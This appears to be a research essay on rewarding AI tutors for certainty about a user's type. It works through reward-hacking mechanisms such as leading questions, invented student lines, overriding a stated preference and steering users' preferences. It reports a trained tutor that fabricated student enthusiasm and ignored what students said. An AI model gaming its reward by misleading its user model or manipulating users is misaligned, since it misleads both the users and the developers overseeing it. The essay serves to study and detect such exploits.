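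Choosing among many questions also favours those whose usefulness the user model overestimates. *DIFFBED* (Saravanan, Knowles and colleagues, 2026) reports that when designs have many dimensions, it is hard to write a likelihood that stays accurate for all of them. Ordinary optimization then exploits the likelihood's flaws, which resembles reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in a way its designer did not intend. A tutor that can word its questions freely has a very large space of designs.

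In *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, Catanach and Das (2023) propose a measure based on the change in log-probability between the flawed model's beliefs before and after the data, averaged over what would happen under the true model. Apart from the discount, this is the average log-accuracy reward, and it can be negative. An experimenter usually doesn't know the true model, so they suggest using a set of plausible models or checking how sensitive the measure is to small changes in the model. A developer with labelled users can estimate the measure more easily, by averaging directly over those users. In *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment*, Callahan and Catanach (2026) show that when the model is wrong, the experiments that look most informative can do harm by producing confident but incorrect conclusions.

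More information can hurt even when the agent's belief is correct, if the agent has a bad rule for acting on that belief. Suppose a tutor teaches with stories unless its probability for "hands-on" exceeds 0.95. At 0.96 it teaches hands-on and is wrong 4% of the time. Another question moves the probability to 0.94 or 0.98 with equal chance. At 0.94 the tutor goes back to stories and is wrong 94% of the time. On average, the question raises its error rate from 4% to 48%. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) gives the exact condition: more information always helps a fixed rule if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of the belief. A rule that picks the best action at every belief meets this condition, but the tutor's rule does not, because its expected loss jumps at 0.95.

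### What robust design can repair

One way to guard against a model that may be wrong is to update beliefs less. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with an exponentiated loss, $\exp(-\omega \ell)$, where the rate $\omega$ sets how strongly the data count. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and $\omega = 1$, this is ordinary updating. With $\omega = 0.5$, a reply that would have multiplied the odds by nine multiplies them by three, so a belief of 0.5 rises to 0.75 instead of 0.9. They mainly use a different loss, which gives less weight to outlying data, and apply it both to updating and to choosing experiments. In an example with two hidden signal sources and partly corrupted measurements, their method found both sources, which the standard method missed.

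Sloman and colleagues likewise removed the extra error in their regression experiments by assuming noisier data. When they repeated the test with the original choice of data points, the improvement was almost the same, so nearly all of it came from less confident predictions rather than better choices. However, the learner then learns less from each observation, which wastes data if the original model was fine.

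These methods need no labels to run, but someone has to decide how much to distrust the model. Barlas and colleagues note that few methods can set $\omega$ before any data exist. Other methods plan for the worst case within a set of models or priors. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* considers priors close to the original in KL divergence, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* protects both the updating and the assumptions about how data arise. The set has to be limited, because an unlimited set would include models of students who answer at random, and no question would be worth asking. The review *Optimal experimental design* lists how to choose the set's size as an open problem. Labelled users are the most direct evidence for that choice.

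### Types that the conversation cannot reveal

The tutor might ask the student who learns best by arguing ten different questions about whether they would like a hands-on activity. Under the user model, 90% of hands-on students and 10% of storytelling students would say yes to each question, but this student says yes five times and no five times. That sequence is equally likely for both listed types, so the belief ends at 0.5/0.5 and the tutor receives no entropy reward overall. A sixth yes in place of a no would have moved the belief to 0.988 for "hands-on", although it would be very little evidence about a student who fits neither description.

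Adding a third type, "something else", helps here. A student of this type is equally likely to answer yes or no. Five yes and five no answers are about 165 times as likely under this type as under either of the others, so even a starting probability of 0.05 rises to about 0.90. This requires no labels, but the tutor learns only that its list of types is inadequate. Someone still has to find out what these students want, and the entropy reward is as high for becoming certain of "something else" as for becoming certain of a useful type.

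A different problem arises when two listed types give the same replies. Some students say they prefer stories and learn best from them, while others say the same but remember more after building something. If no available question separates these groups, their relative odds stay at the prior. Suppose there is also a third type, hands-on students who describe themselves correctly, and all three are equally likely. An exact belief can rule out "hands-on", which reduces the uncertainty from 1.10 nats to 0.69. No further entropy reward is available after that, as it should be. The tutor can earn the rest only if the user model wrongly treats an irrelevant detail, such as message length, as evidence.

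To separate the groups, the tutor has to observe something other than stated preferences. It could teach one topic each way and compare quiz results. A developer could also reward the user model for predicting the student's later choices or results. The reward would be the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. This doesn't require anyone to label students by type, but it requires an outcome for each scored student, which may arrive weeks later. Choices are imperfect evidence, since a student may keep choosing stories while learning less from them.

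### How much an overconfident belief is overpaid

Even when the belief points to the likelier type, it can be too sure. Let $b(u)$ be the probability that the user model gives to type $u$, and let $p(u)$ be how often that type is true when the user model outputs this belief. The average log-accuracy is then $\sum_u p(u) \ln b(u)$. The entropy reward uses $-H(b) = \sum_u b(u) \ln b(u)$ instead, as if the types were true as often as the belief claims. The difference is the overpayment:

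$$\sum_u b(u) \ln b(u) - \sum_u p(u) \ln b(u) = \sum_u \big(b(u) - p(u)\big) \ln b(u)$$

The excess reward is zero when the belief is calibrated, consistent with the identity derived earlier. For two types it simplifies to $(b - p) \ln \frac{b}{1-b}$, where $b$ and $p$ refer to the favoured type. The logarithm is positive because $b$ exceeds one half, so an overconfident belief earns too much and an underconfident one too little.

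Suppose the user model moves from 0.5/0.5 to 0.9/0.1 but is right only 70% of the time at that level. The entropy reward is 0.37 nats, while the log-accuracy reward averages −0.07, so the entropy reward is too high by 0.2 × ln 9 = 0.44 nats. By log accuracy, the tutor would have done slightly better to stay at 0.5/0.5. A belief of 0.9 has to be right at least 73% of the time to beat an even one, and a belief of 0.99 at least 85% of the time. If the actual accuracy $p$ stays at 0.7 while the stated probability $b$ rises to 0.99, the excess grows to 1.33 nats, and it has no upper limit as $b$ approaches 1.

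The entropy reward is therefore the average log-accuracy reward plus any increase in excess reward. Training increases the sum, so if making the user model overconfident is easier than learning about the student, the tutor can gain more in excess reward than it loses in log-accuracy reward.

The standard reply is to check calibration on held-out users, meaning users who played no part in building the user model, and correct the stated probabilities. If a type assigned a probability of 0.9 is correct only 70% of the time, the corrected belief is 0.7/0.3 and the entropy reward for the step drops from 0.37 to 0.08 nats. This check requires the true types of a sample of users. With 100 users at a stated probability of 0.9, the standard error on the observed frequency is about 3 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 900 users. The labeled conversations also have to be with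 the current tutor, since training changes how it talks.

### Leading questions, worked in full

Suppose half of all students are hands-on and half prefer stories. A tutor can ask a neutral question, such as "Do you want to build something today?", or a leading one, such as "Building something would be much more fun, wouldn't it?" The user model doesn't account for the wording. For either question, it gives hands-on students a 90% chance of answering "yes" and story students a 10% chance. These rates are accurate for neutral questions, but leading questions get "yes" from 99% of hands-on students and 95% of story students. The tutor asks either two neutral questions or two leading ones, and the two answers are independent given the student's type.

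| Answers | Belief in "hands-on" | Entropy | Neutral: hands-on / story students | Leading: hands-on / story students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.988 | 0.07 | 81% / 1% | 98.01% / 90.25% |
| One of each | 0.5 | 0.69 | 18% / 18% | 1.98% / 9.5% |
| No, no | 0.012 | 0.07 | 1% / 81% | 0.01% / 0.25% |

The first question earns an entropy reward of 0.37 nats whatever its wording and whatever the answer, because the belief always moves to 0.9 for one type. Neutral and leading questions differ in average reward only after the second question. Two matching answers leave 0.066 nats of entropy, while a contradiction returns the belief to 0.5/0.5 and cancels the earlier reward. Neutral questions get matching answers from 82% of students, so the average entropy after two of them is 0.82 × 0.066 + 0.18 × 0.693 = 0.18 nats, a fall of 0.51. Leading questions get matching answers from 94%, so the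 average entropy is 0.10 nats, a fall of 0.59. A tutor that learns from the entropy reward alone will therefore ask leading questions.

The log-accuracy reward for two neutral questions also averages 0.51, as it should for a calibrated belief. For two leading questions, it averages +0.67 with hands-on students and −3.35 with story students, or −1.34 overall. For nine in ten story students, the agent ends up with a belief of 0.988 in the wrong type. Among all students who say yes twice to leading questions, only 52% are actually hands-on. The overpayment formula gives 1.93 nats on average, the difference between 0.59 and −1.34.

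Leading questions have an advantage of only 0.08 nats over neutral ones, or 0.7 points at the tutor's weight of 9, ignoring the discount. A judge that deducted that much for teaching in the wrong style could outweigh this advantage, but the judge in the tutoring experiment doesn't account for style.

A calibration check on held-out students before training would have shown no error, because the user model is perfectly calibrated for neutral questions. Robust updating reduces the damage but does not remove the incentive. The table below compares the original user model with one that uses $\omega = 0.5$ and one that uses the true answer rates for each wording.

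| User model | Entropy reward: neutral / leading | Log-accuracy reward: neutral / leading |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes 90% reliability | 0.51 / 0.59 | 0.51 / −1.34 |
| Same, with $\omega = 0.5$ | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.46 / −0.44 |
| Accounts for the wording | 0.51 / 0.015 | 0.51 / 0.015 |

Only the user model that accounts for the tutor's prompting makes the neutral question the better choice. But to learn that 95% of students who prefer stories say yes to a leading question, the developer has to ask it of students already known to have that preference, and a language model can keep generating new wordings to test. Restricting the tutor to a fixed set of questions would limit the labels needed but make the conversation less natural.

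A check that needs no labels can catch some of the problem. An answer can't carry more information about the student than its own entropy. Here, 97% of students say yes to a leading question, so the answer's entropy is 0.13 nats, but the user model's entropy falls by 0.37 nats after the first question. That drop is larger than the answer can justify. The check can still miss errors, because answers chosen by coin toss would have high entropy but reveal nothing about the students.

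### Riggable and influenceable learning

The two leading questions raise the average probability of "hands-on" from 0.5 to 0.96, while neutral ones leave it at 0.5. If the agent updated its belief about a fixed type exactly, the average would not change. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn which reward function to pursue while already pursuing it, and defines two relevant properties of such learning. Learning is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function learned depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent discovers by ordinary Bayesian updating.

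One example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. It is easier to earn reward as a banker. If the parents are certain to give the same answer, but the child doesn't know which, asking either one reveals the same fact, so the learning is uninfluenceable. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child picks a career by picking a parent, so the learning is riggable. If the parents' answers are independent and each is equally likely to be either career, the learning is unriggable but influenceable. Neither parent favours a career on average, but when they disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the result.

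Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of this problem, where each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward and the banker's goal is worth 10. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent with riggable learning took a detour to hear "banker" from the mother, although it could already predict her answer. It earned 9.5, whereas going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking and went for the money, because remaining undecided let it count half of the banker's reward.

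For the tutor, the same definitions apply to the belief about the user type. The motive is different, because a tutor rewarded for reducing entropy has no preferred type. It steers towards "hands-on" only because its leading question points that way, and an equally effective question in favour of stories would earn the same reward. The tutor would come to prefer one type if the judge scored lessons against the style that the user model had inferred. A tutor that found it easier to teach with stories would then gain by steering every student towards them.

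Developers can check for rigging without labels by randomly assigning students to two versions of the tutor and comparing the average beliefs, which should match. Passing this test isn't enough, because learning can be unriggable and still completely wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess agent that plays white or black depending on a coin flip, with the goal of making its own side win. Before the flip, it can swap the goals so that it is rewarded for losing. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier.

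For the tutor, this would be a question so convoluted that 90% of students of each type give the answer the user model expects from the other type. The average belief would stay at 0.5, and the entropy reward for two such questions would be 0.51, the same as for two neutral questions. The log-accuracy reward would average −3.00. Checking the beliefs alone cannot distinguish these questions from neutral ones, but trying them on a few students of known type would probably be enough to reveal such a complete reversal.

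Armstrong and colleagues propose that the agent learn what the answer *would have been* under a fixed default policy. The agent can still influence what people say, but doing so no longer changes what it is trying to learn. A developer could approximate this by asking every student a few scripted neutral questions before the tutor speaks, and computing the belief from those answers alone. The developer would then need labels only to check the script, but the belief couldn't improve with anything the student says later. The researchers also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to rule out rigging has to decide a great deal in advance.

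### When the agent changes the preference

All of this assumes, as Wan and colleagues do, that the student has one true type throughout. Suppose instead that a student starts out preferring stories, and the tutor provides hands-on activities until the student comes to prefer them. The belief starts at 0.5/0.5 and ends at 0.99 for "hands-on". The log-accuracy reward is +0.68 if the true type is the student's preference at the end, and −3.91 if it is the preference at the start. The conversation doesn't determine which preference to use as the true type.

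Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this kind of problem with a model in which the user's way of evaluating outcomes can change over time and the AI can influence it. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He doesn't want to see them now, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want to see them all the time. Carroll and colleagues call this problem *normatively ambiguous* because no policy is best by both his current standards and the ones he would have as a conspiracy theorist.

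Suppose the system maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he judges it at each moment. The first exposure counts as −100, but each later one counts as +100 because Bob has changed. If there are more than two steps, the best policy is to expose him every time. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences removes this incentive if he starts out uninterested, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him that way. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that follows a user's initial preferences and so keeps encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the user would have come to question. They compare eight definitions of what an AI should optimize when preferences change and find that each one either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is the only optimal choice in many settings.

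A grounded reward does not avoid this problem. If the log-accuracy reward uses the student's final preference, a tutor can earn nearly the maximum of 0.69 nats by turning every student into a hands-on learner, compared with 0.51 nats for asking two neutral questions. Its beliefs about the students would be accurate and calibrated. Scoring the user model on students' later choices has the same weakness, because those choices come after the tutor's influence. If the reward uses the initial preference instead, the tutor gains nothing by changing it. But the user model then has to ignore real changes, so the tutor would keep giving stories to a student who has outgrown them.

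A developer could randomly assign some students to a neutral tutor and compare their later choices with those of students who had the trained tutor. This would show how much the trained tutor shifted preferences on average, but not what any particular student would have preferred otherwise. It also wouldn't show whether the shift was bad. A student who had never tried building anything may be glad that the tutor introduced it. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story in Bob's example can make the influence seem desirable while the mathematics stays the same. More data on students' choices can't settle whether a shift is bad, so the developer has to decide which changes a tutor may cause before choosing whose preference, and at what time, counts as the true type.

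## Training experiments that compare entropy rewards with grounded rewards

A tutor rewarded for certainty could get more reward by making its user model confident in a wrong conclusion, but training doesn't necessarily find every exploit. The most direct evidence comes from Wan and colleagues, who trained the same kind of agent on entropy rewards and on grounded rewards. They tested their method, CURIO (Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective), on two tasks. On the exercise recommendation task, entropy rewards worked almost as well as grounded ones. On the tutoring task, entropy rewards produced tutors that suited one type of student very well and the other very badly.

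### Four models, only one of which learns

The agent in training, called the policy, is Gemma 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. It talks to a simulated user, and the larger Gemma 7B acts as the user model. In the tutoring task, a fourth model, the reward model, scores the finished conversation.

Training updates only the policy and leaves the larger user model frozen. If the policy happens to produce wording that misleads the user model, the same wording will therefore keep misleading it for the rest of training.

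Wan and colleagues trained a baseline policy on the task reward alone, and others on the task reward plus one of their six intrinsic rewards.

### Recommending exercise

Each simulated user in this task has a profile of 20 attributes, and 5 of them determine which of 8 exercise strategies is right for that user. The advisor asks questions over several turns, then recommends a strategy, and earns the task reward only if the strategy is right. A random pick would be right one time in eight.

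Wan and colleagues tested each trained advisor in 200 conversations. The standard errors below follow from that number.

| Training | Success | Correct out of 200 | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.0% | 108 | 3.5 |
| Task reward only | 68.5% | 137 | 3.3 |
| With per-turn entropy | 82.0% | 164 | 2.7 |
| With entropy difference | 84.0% | 168 | 2.6 |
| With log-accuracy difference | 86.0% | 172 | 2.5 |
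| With accuracy difference | 87.5% | 175 | 2.3 |

The entropy difference improved on the task reward alone by 15.5 points (standard error 4.2), so chance in the choice of conversations is unlikely to explain the gain. But the best grounded reward beat the entropy difference by only 3.5 points (standard error 3.5), with a 95% interval from about −3 to +10 points. Wan and colleagues would have needed about 800 conversations with each advisor to detect a difference this small, or fewer if both advisors had talked to the same users and the analysis had compared them user by user.

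These errors account only for the choice of test conversations. Reinforcement learning can also produce quite different results with a different random seed, so the table is better evidence about these particular advisors than about the rewards used to train them.

The experiment shows that if an agent already gets a correct signal at the end, rewarding it for certainty along the way can help it learn to use the conversation. The 84% is not evidence that an agent can learn to personalize without labels, because the task reward already used the true answer. The advisor received that reward for recommending the strategy that the user's profile called for, and anyone who can compute it knows enough to compute a grounded reward. The entropy reward therefore did not reduce the information the developers needed.

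The task reward also limits the harm from false certainty. Suppose the advisor learned to make the user model certain that the same strategy suits every user. It would collect the entropy reward, but if it then recommended that strategy to everyone, most of its recommendations would be wrong. It could mislead the user model and still recommend correctly, since the recommendation doesn't have to follow the user model's belief. But it seems unlikely to learn this, because finding out the truth earns both rewards.

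A better test of label-free training would give the task reward for, say, one user in twenty and only the entropy reward for the rest. If success stayed near 84%, the entropy reward would be replacing labels.

Wan and colleagues also found that the baseline did noticeably worse with new users than with those it had trained on. They suspect that it had memorized links between superficial details in the training profiles and the right strategies. Each profile had 15 irrelevant attributes, so there were many accidental links to memorize. The advisors with intrinsic rewards generalized better, and the researchers attribute this to their having learned how to find out about a user. The explanation is plausible, and it fits the theory of shaping, in which an extra reward helps training find a good policy that the task reward alone would also have favoured.

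### What the advisor's first question is worth

An advisor that can ask only a few questions should know which ones matter. For a user who answers truthfully, the expected information gain of a question is

$$H(\text{answer}) - \sum_s P(s)\, H(\text{answer} \mid s)$$

where $s$ runs over the eight strategies. A question scores highly if its answer is hard to predict beforehand but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the right strategy. The first version of the CURIO paper gives the probabilities behind the simulated profiles in an appendix, and with those the five relevant attributes have the following values as opening questions.

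| Opening question about | Expected information gain (nats) |
|---|---|
| Liking for the outdoors | 0.67 |
| Injury | 0.56 |
| Extroversion | 0.44 |
| Income | 0.23 |
| Motivation | 0.15 |

Asking about the outdoors gives close to 0.69 nats of information, the most a yes-or-no question can give. Asking about motivation gives less than a quarter as much. Wan and colleagues found that none of their advisors had learned to ask about motivation.

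The table covers only the first question, and a question's value can rise as the conversation goes on, so that omission may be less sensible than it looks. A value of 0.15 nats could arise, for example, from an attribute with two equally common values that decides between two strategies for 22% of users and makes no difference to the rest. Averaged over all users, asking about it is worth 0.22 × 0.69 = 0.15 nats. Once the advisor knows that a user belongs to the 22%, the same question is worth the full 0.69 nats.

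In that arrangement, an advisor that learned everything else perfectly and guessed in the remaining cases would succeed for 89% of users. That figure would be slightly higher if one value of the attribute is more common than the other, because guessing would work better. The best advisor in the experiment reached 87.5%, so the unasked question could account for many of its failures, though other mistakes could produce the same number.

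More labels for the reward might not help. If the user model is calibrated, the log-accuracy reward for a badly timed question about motivation is, on average, as small as the entropy reward. The policy has to ask the question at the right moment, with the right users, often enough for the reward to stand out from the noise. Some example conversations that contain the question might help more than a grounded reward.

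### Tutoring, where the task reward ignores the student

In the tutoring task, the reward model's score does not depend on the student's preferred style, so it does not correct a tutor that settles on the wrong style.

Even the baseline exploited the reward model. Wan and colleagues report that it adopted a hybrid style, a "role-playing video", which matches neither of the two preferences but scored spuriously well. The experiment therefore compares the other tutors with a baseline that had stopped adapting to its students. A tutor could beat it on personalization simply by keeping to the style the student prefers.

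To compare two tutors, the researchers gave Gemini, Google's larger model, a conversation from each. They asked it separately which lesson better suited the student's true preference and which conversation was better in general quality. All the accuracy-based rewards, including log-accuracy, improved personalization significantly. Most intrinsic rewards lowered quality somewhat, though the difference forms lowered it less. But the log-accuracy difference beat the baseline and every other intrinsic reward on quality. The abstract of the version of CURIO published at NeurIPS in 2025 claims better personalization while maintaining quality. Of the six rewards, log-accuracy fits that claim best.

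Tutors trained on the entropy rewards won 96% to 100% of the personalization comparisons against the baseline for one type of student and 0% for the other. If both types are equally common, the overall win rate is 48% to 50%, which hides this difference and makes the tutors look about equal to the baseline.

A tutor that is only slightly worse every time still has a win rate of 0%, so the figures show which tutor was better much more clearly than they show by how much. But a split this complete is what one would expect from a tutor that teaches everyone the same way, and it is hard to get from one that finds out what each student likes.

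The rewards themselves suggest why this happened. Take a tutor that always brings the belief from 0.5/0.5 to 0.99 for "hands-on", with equal numbers of both types of student:

| Reward as a difference, undiscounted | Hands-on student | Storytelling student | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | +0.64 | +0.64 | +0.64 |
| Accuracy | +0.49 | −0.49 | 0 |
| Log-accuracy | +0.68 | −3.91 | −1.61 |

At the tutor's weight of 9, this behaviour would earn 5.7 units under the entropy reward and lose 14.5 under log-accuracy. Under plain accuracy it would earn nothing on average, no worse than learning nothing but much worse than finding out the truth.

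### Why a tutor would override a stated preference

In a transcript from the tutor trained on the entropy difference, the student says they like stories, but the tutor insists on hands-on activities. The tutor also writes some of the student's lines, so part of the enthusiasm in the conversation comes from the tutor. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and think the policy is trying to convince the user model.

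Invented lines can greatly shift the user model's estimate if it treats them as the student's own. Suppose the student's real statement lowers the probability of "hands-on" to 0.1, and each invented line multiplies the odds in favour of "hands-on" by nine. One invented line brings the probability back to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.9.

The entropy reward doesn't explain the override, because once the student has said that they like stories, the tutor could earn just as much entropy reward by accepting that preference.

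One possible explanation is that a single teaching style is simpler to learn. A tutor that adapts to each student has to notice what the student said and then choose between two ways of teaching. A tutor that pushes hands-on activities needs only one routine, and if that routine makes the user model certain whatever the student prefers, the entropy reward is equally high. Any small advantage of one style early in training, such as slightly better scores from the reward model, would then lead the policy to use that style more and more. Under a grounded reward, the single routine scores poorly with half of the students, so training favors learning both.

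The same idea may explain why the accuracy-based rewards led tutors to *teach* in the right style, not just identify it. The task reward gives no credit for adapting the lesson. But the user model's input is the whole conversation, including what the tutor says. A lesson full of stories probably looks like a lesson with a student who likes stories, so the tutor can raise the probability of the true type by teaching in the matching style. On this account, entropy and accuracy-based rewards both favor conversations that make one type look obvious, but the accuracy-based rewards also require it to be the right type.

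That is a conjecture, but it would be fairly easy to test. The developer could hide the teacher's messages from the user model and train again. If the accuracy-trained tutors still identified the student but stopped adapting the lesson, the adaptation was a way of signalling to the user model. Hiding everything the policy writes would also remove the invented lines. But a student's "yes, let's do that" means little without the question before it, so the user model would need some neutral summary of the teacher's proposal.

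### Was the user model fooled, or was the student swayed?

When a student starts by asking for stories and the conversation ends with the user model certain of "hands-on", the policy may have caused the user model to make a wrong prediction while the student still wanted stories. Or it may have persuaded the simulated student to want activities, which the user model then predicted correctly. The win rates by student type are compatible with both explanations. They also fit a third, in which the user model correctly identifies that the student prefers stories, but the tutor continues with activities because the task reward doesn't penalize it for doing so.

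The missing measurement is of what the student wants at the end of the lesson, taken without using the tutor or the user model. With a simulated student, a developer can copy the student at any point in the lesson, ask the copy a question, and discard it so that the answer never enters the conversation. *SPASM* (2026) uses a similar method to measure how simulated personas change. It asks each persona about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation, repeats the questions during it, and converts the answers into numerical vectors. Drift is the cosine distance between the vectors for the first answer and a later one, which measures how much their directions differ.

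For the tutor, a distance would be less useful than a choice between the two styles, since it shows that an answer has changed but not whether it now favours activities. The possible results for a student who was assigned stories are then easy to read:

| Student's private choice after the lesson | User model's belief | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | Hands-on | The tutor fooled the user model |
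| Hands-on | Hands-on | The student's preference moved |
| Stories | Stories | The tutor ignored a preference that the user model had identified |

The middle row needs a comparison group because language models often fail to stay in character, with or without a persuasive partner. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, report that off-the-shelf models playing users often drift from their personas or contradict what they said earlier. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) notes that if a simulated student's behaviour shifts during a session, the pattern a researcher sees may reflect an unstable model rather than anything about teaching. The developer should therefore also have the same simulated students talk to the tutor as it was before reinforcement learning. If 80% of them switch to activities with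 the new tutor and only 20% do with the old one, the new tutor caused most of the switching, but if 70% do with the old one, most of it is drift.

Private answers can also mislead, because what a model says about itself can differ from how it acts. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) cites an evaluation of 25 language models in which the models' self-reported dispositions did not predict how they ranked on actual behaviour. A choice with consequences would be better evidence. For example, the copied student could pick its next lesson, and the experiment could record whether it then takes part.

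*Prompting Against Persona Drift* compares scheduled reminders that put a simulated person back in character with reminders given when drift appears. Reminders could also help separate the explanations here. A developer could tell the simulated student before every reply that it loves stories. If the user model still ended up certain of "hands-on", persuasion would be unlikely to be the main cause.

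The answer matters because the remedies differ. If the tutor had made the user model's belief wrong, a better model, or one that ignores what the tutor makes up, would help. Neither would help if the tutor had changed the student's preference, because the model's belief would match the new preference. The grounded rewards in CURIO work against both problems because they use the style that the researchers assigned to the student before the lesson, but real students have no assigned style.

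Swaying a simulated student is also not good evidence of how easily a teacher could change what a real student likes. The instruction to prefer stories normally stays in the simulated student's prompt throughout, so if the student begins to ask for activities, it has stopped following that instruction. This may be because the teacher was persuasive or because language models tend to go along with what they have just read.

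### Agreeable users and what they do to the comparison

The experiment used no human users, so its results depend on how the simulated ones behave. Later work found that simulated users differ systematically from people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users included words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns in conversations with AI agents, compared with 19.9% for human users. They also asked questions in 18.8% of turns, compared with 9.8% for humans. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns as a simulated user were short, compared with 15.3% of people's turns. Another simulator, UserLM-8b, gave 4.8 identifying details per turn, while people gave 2.6. The paper concludes that simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents.

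These studies used other models and tasks, mostly customer service and similar tasks, so their figures don't apply directly to Gemma playing a student. The direction of the differences is still informative, but its implications differ for the two CURIO tasks.

In the exercise task, questions help because the users are talkative and cooperative. A real person may answer "not sure" or give a single word, so the advisor would learn less per question. The gains from 68.5% to 84% or 87.5% would therefore probably be somewhat smaller with real users, for both entropy and grounded rewards.

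In the tutoring task, the students' agreeableness makes honest questions less informative. Suppose the tutor asks whether the student would like to build something, and 90% of hands-on students say yes. If only 10% of storytelling students say yes, the question gives 0.37 nats of information. If politeness raises that share to 60%, the question gives only 0.06 nats. An honest tutor can then earn little entropy reward, while a tutor that misleads its user model can earn as much as before. If real students objected more clearly, honest questions would be more informative and false certainty would be harder to produce, so the complete split between the two types may overstate what would happen with people.

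Real students can also leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* compared simulated customers with records of real purchases and found that the simulations couldn't represent declining willingness in the specific people whose willingness declined. A storytelling student whose teacher keeps proposing experiments may well become less willing to continue. In CURIO's simulation, the student stays until the lesson ends, and the tutor is never penalized for annoying anyone. In a real product, some of these students would leave early. That would reduce the tutor's reward if the developer counted early exits as failures. Otherwise, the departures would mainly remove from the data the students for whom the tutor works worst.

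Some of this can be fixed. *Lost in Simulation* reports that telling simulated users to be less polite reduced the gaps for the groups where they had been largest. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train simulated users themselves, in the roles of a patient, a student and a chat partner. They rewarded each simulated user for staying consistent with its persona and its earlier lines, and for answering questions consistently. They report that this reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. Repeating the tutoring experiment with a student trained this way would be an inexpensive way to see how much of the controlling behaviour depended on a student that gives in. However, a more consistent student isn't necessarily more realistic, since people do change their minds.

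### Two types, one judge and a result that reversed

With only two types of student, a tutor that treats everyone alike looks better than it should. If it always uses one style, it is right for half of the students, and the failure shows up only when researchers split the results by type, as Wan and colleagues did. With eight equally common types, it would be right for only one in eight, and its low average win rate would reveal the problem. Anyone who tests an entropy reward should also split the results by type and report the type for which the agent does worst.

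The judge is also a language model. Gemini and Gemma both come from Google, so they may share preferences about what a good lesson sounds like. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* repeats its measurements with a model from a second family to guard against such problems, and the CURIO comparisons would benefit from the same check. A biased judge could easily distort small differences in conversation quality. Bias is less likely to explain win rates of nearly 100% with one type of student and 0% with the other, because the judge and the tutor were the same in both cases and only the student's preference changed.

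The results for the information-gain reward should be treated with more caution. In the first version of Wan and colleagues' paper, posted in April 2025, the tutor trained on information gain won 74% of its comparisons with the baseline. In the second version, posted in July, it won 7%. Sampling error can't explain the 67-point difference, because the standard error would be at most 10 points even with just 50 comparisons in each version. Something else must have changed, such as the training run, the prompts or the judging method.

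The later figure is what theory would suggest, because information gain rewards swings in the belief in any direction, but the earlier figure would have looked convincing on its own. If one of six rewards can go from clearly better than the baseline to clearly worse, modest differences among the other five shouldn't count for much until someone trains the tutors again. The split under the entropy rewards is better supported, because theory predicts that such tutors are possible, both forms of the reward produced them, and the transcript shows an example. It would still be useful to know whether a different random seed produces a tutor that favours stories or one that adapts.

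### What has followed

No independent group seems to have published a replication of the comparison as of October 2026. Related research has mostly turned to studying the simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulated user affects a trained assistant's ability to work with people. If so, Wan and colleagues had no systematic evidence on how much their choice of simulated student would matter.

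The closest relative of the CURIO reward is in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025). Its simulator assigns each user a hidden archetype, and the coach earns a bonus when uncertainty about the archetype falls:

$$r_t = \max\{0,\; H(b_{t-1}) - H(b_t)\}$$

This bonus has a weight of only 0.1 or 0.2 and applies only in the first two turns. The paper says the bonus should complement the other rewards and never replace them.

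This design avoids some of CURIO's problems by keeping the bonus small. Over two turns, the falls in entropy total at most $\ln n$ for $n$ archetypes, so with a weight of 0.2 and two archetypes, a coach can earn at most 0.14 units from false certainty. The maximum for the CURIO tutor, ignoring the discount, is 9 × 0.69 = 6.2. The two experiments scale their task rewards differently, so the ratio of these numbers isn't exact, but the coach clearly has less to gain. Stopping after two turns also removes any reason to prolong the conversation to earn more bonus.

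The drawback is that the coach isn't rewarded for questions that become useful later. The advisor's question about motivation is one of these if it matters only for users whom the advisor has already partly identified. The coach would be rewarded for asking it at the start, when it is worth little, but not in the fifth turn, when it might settle what the user prefers.

Taking the maximum with zero also means that the coach gets no penalty when entropy rises, so the bonus is no longer a potential difference, and on average it overstates what the coach has learned. For example, if the belief is 0.9/0.1 and the coach asks a question that 90% of the first type and 10% of the second answer with "yes", the expected fall in entropy is 0.15 nats. The expected bonus before weighting is 0.21, because it leaves out the rise in entropy after a "no". A user model whose belief fluctuated without any new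 information about the user would also produce a positive bonus on average. This hardly matters with a weight of 0.2 and two turns, but with CURIO's weight of 9 and a bonus on every turn, a policy could collect a large reward by making the user model's belief fluctuate.

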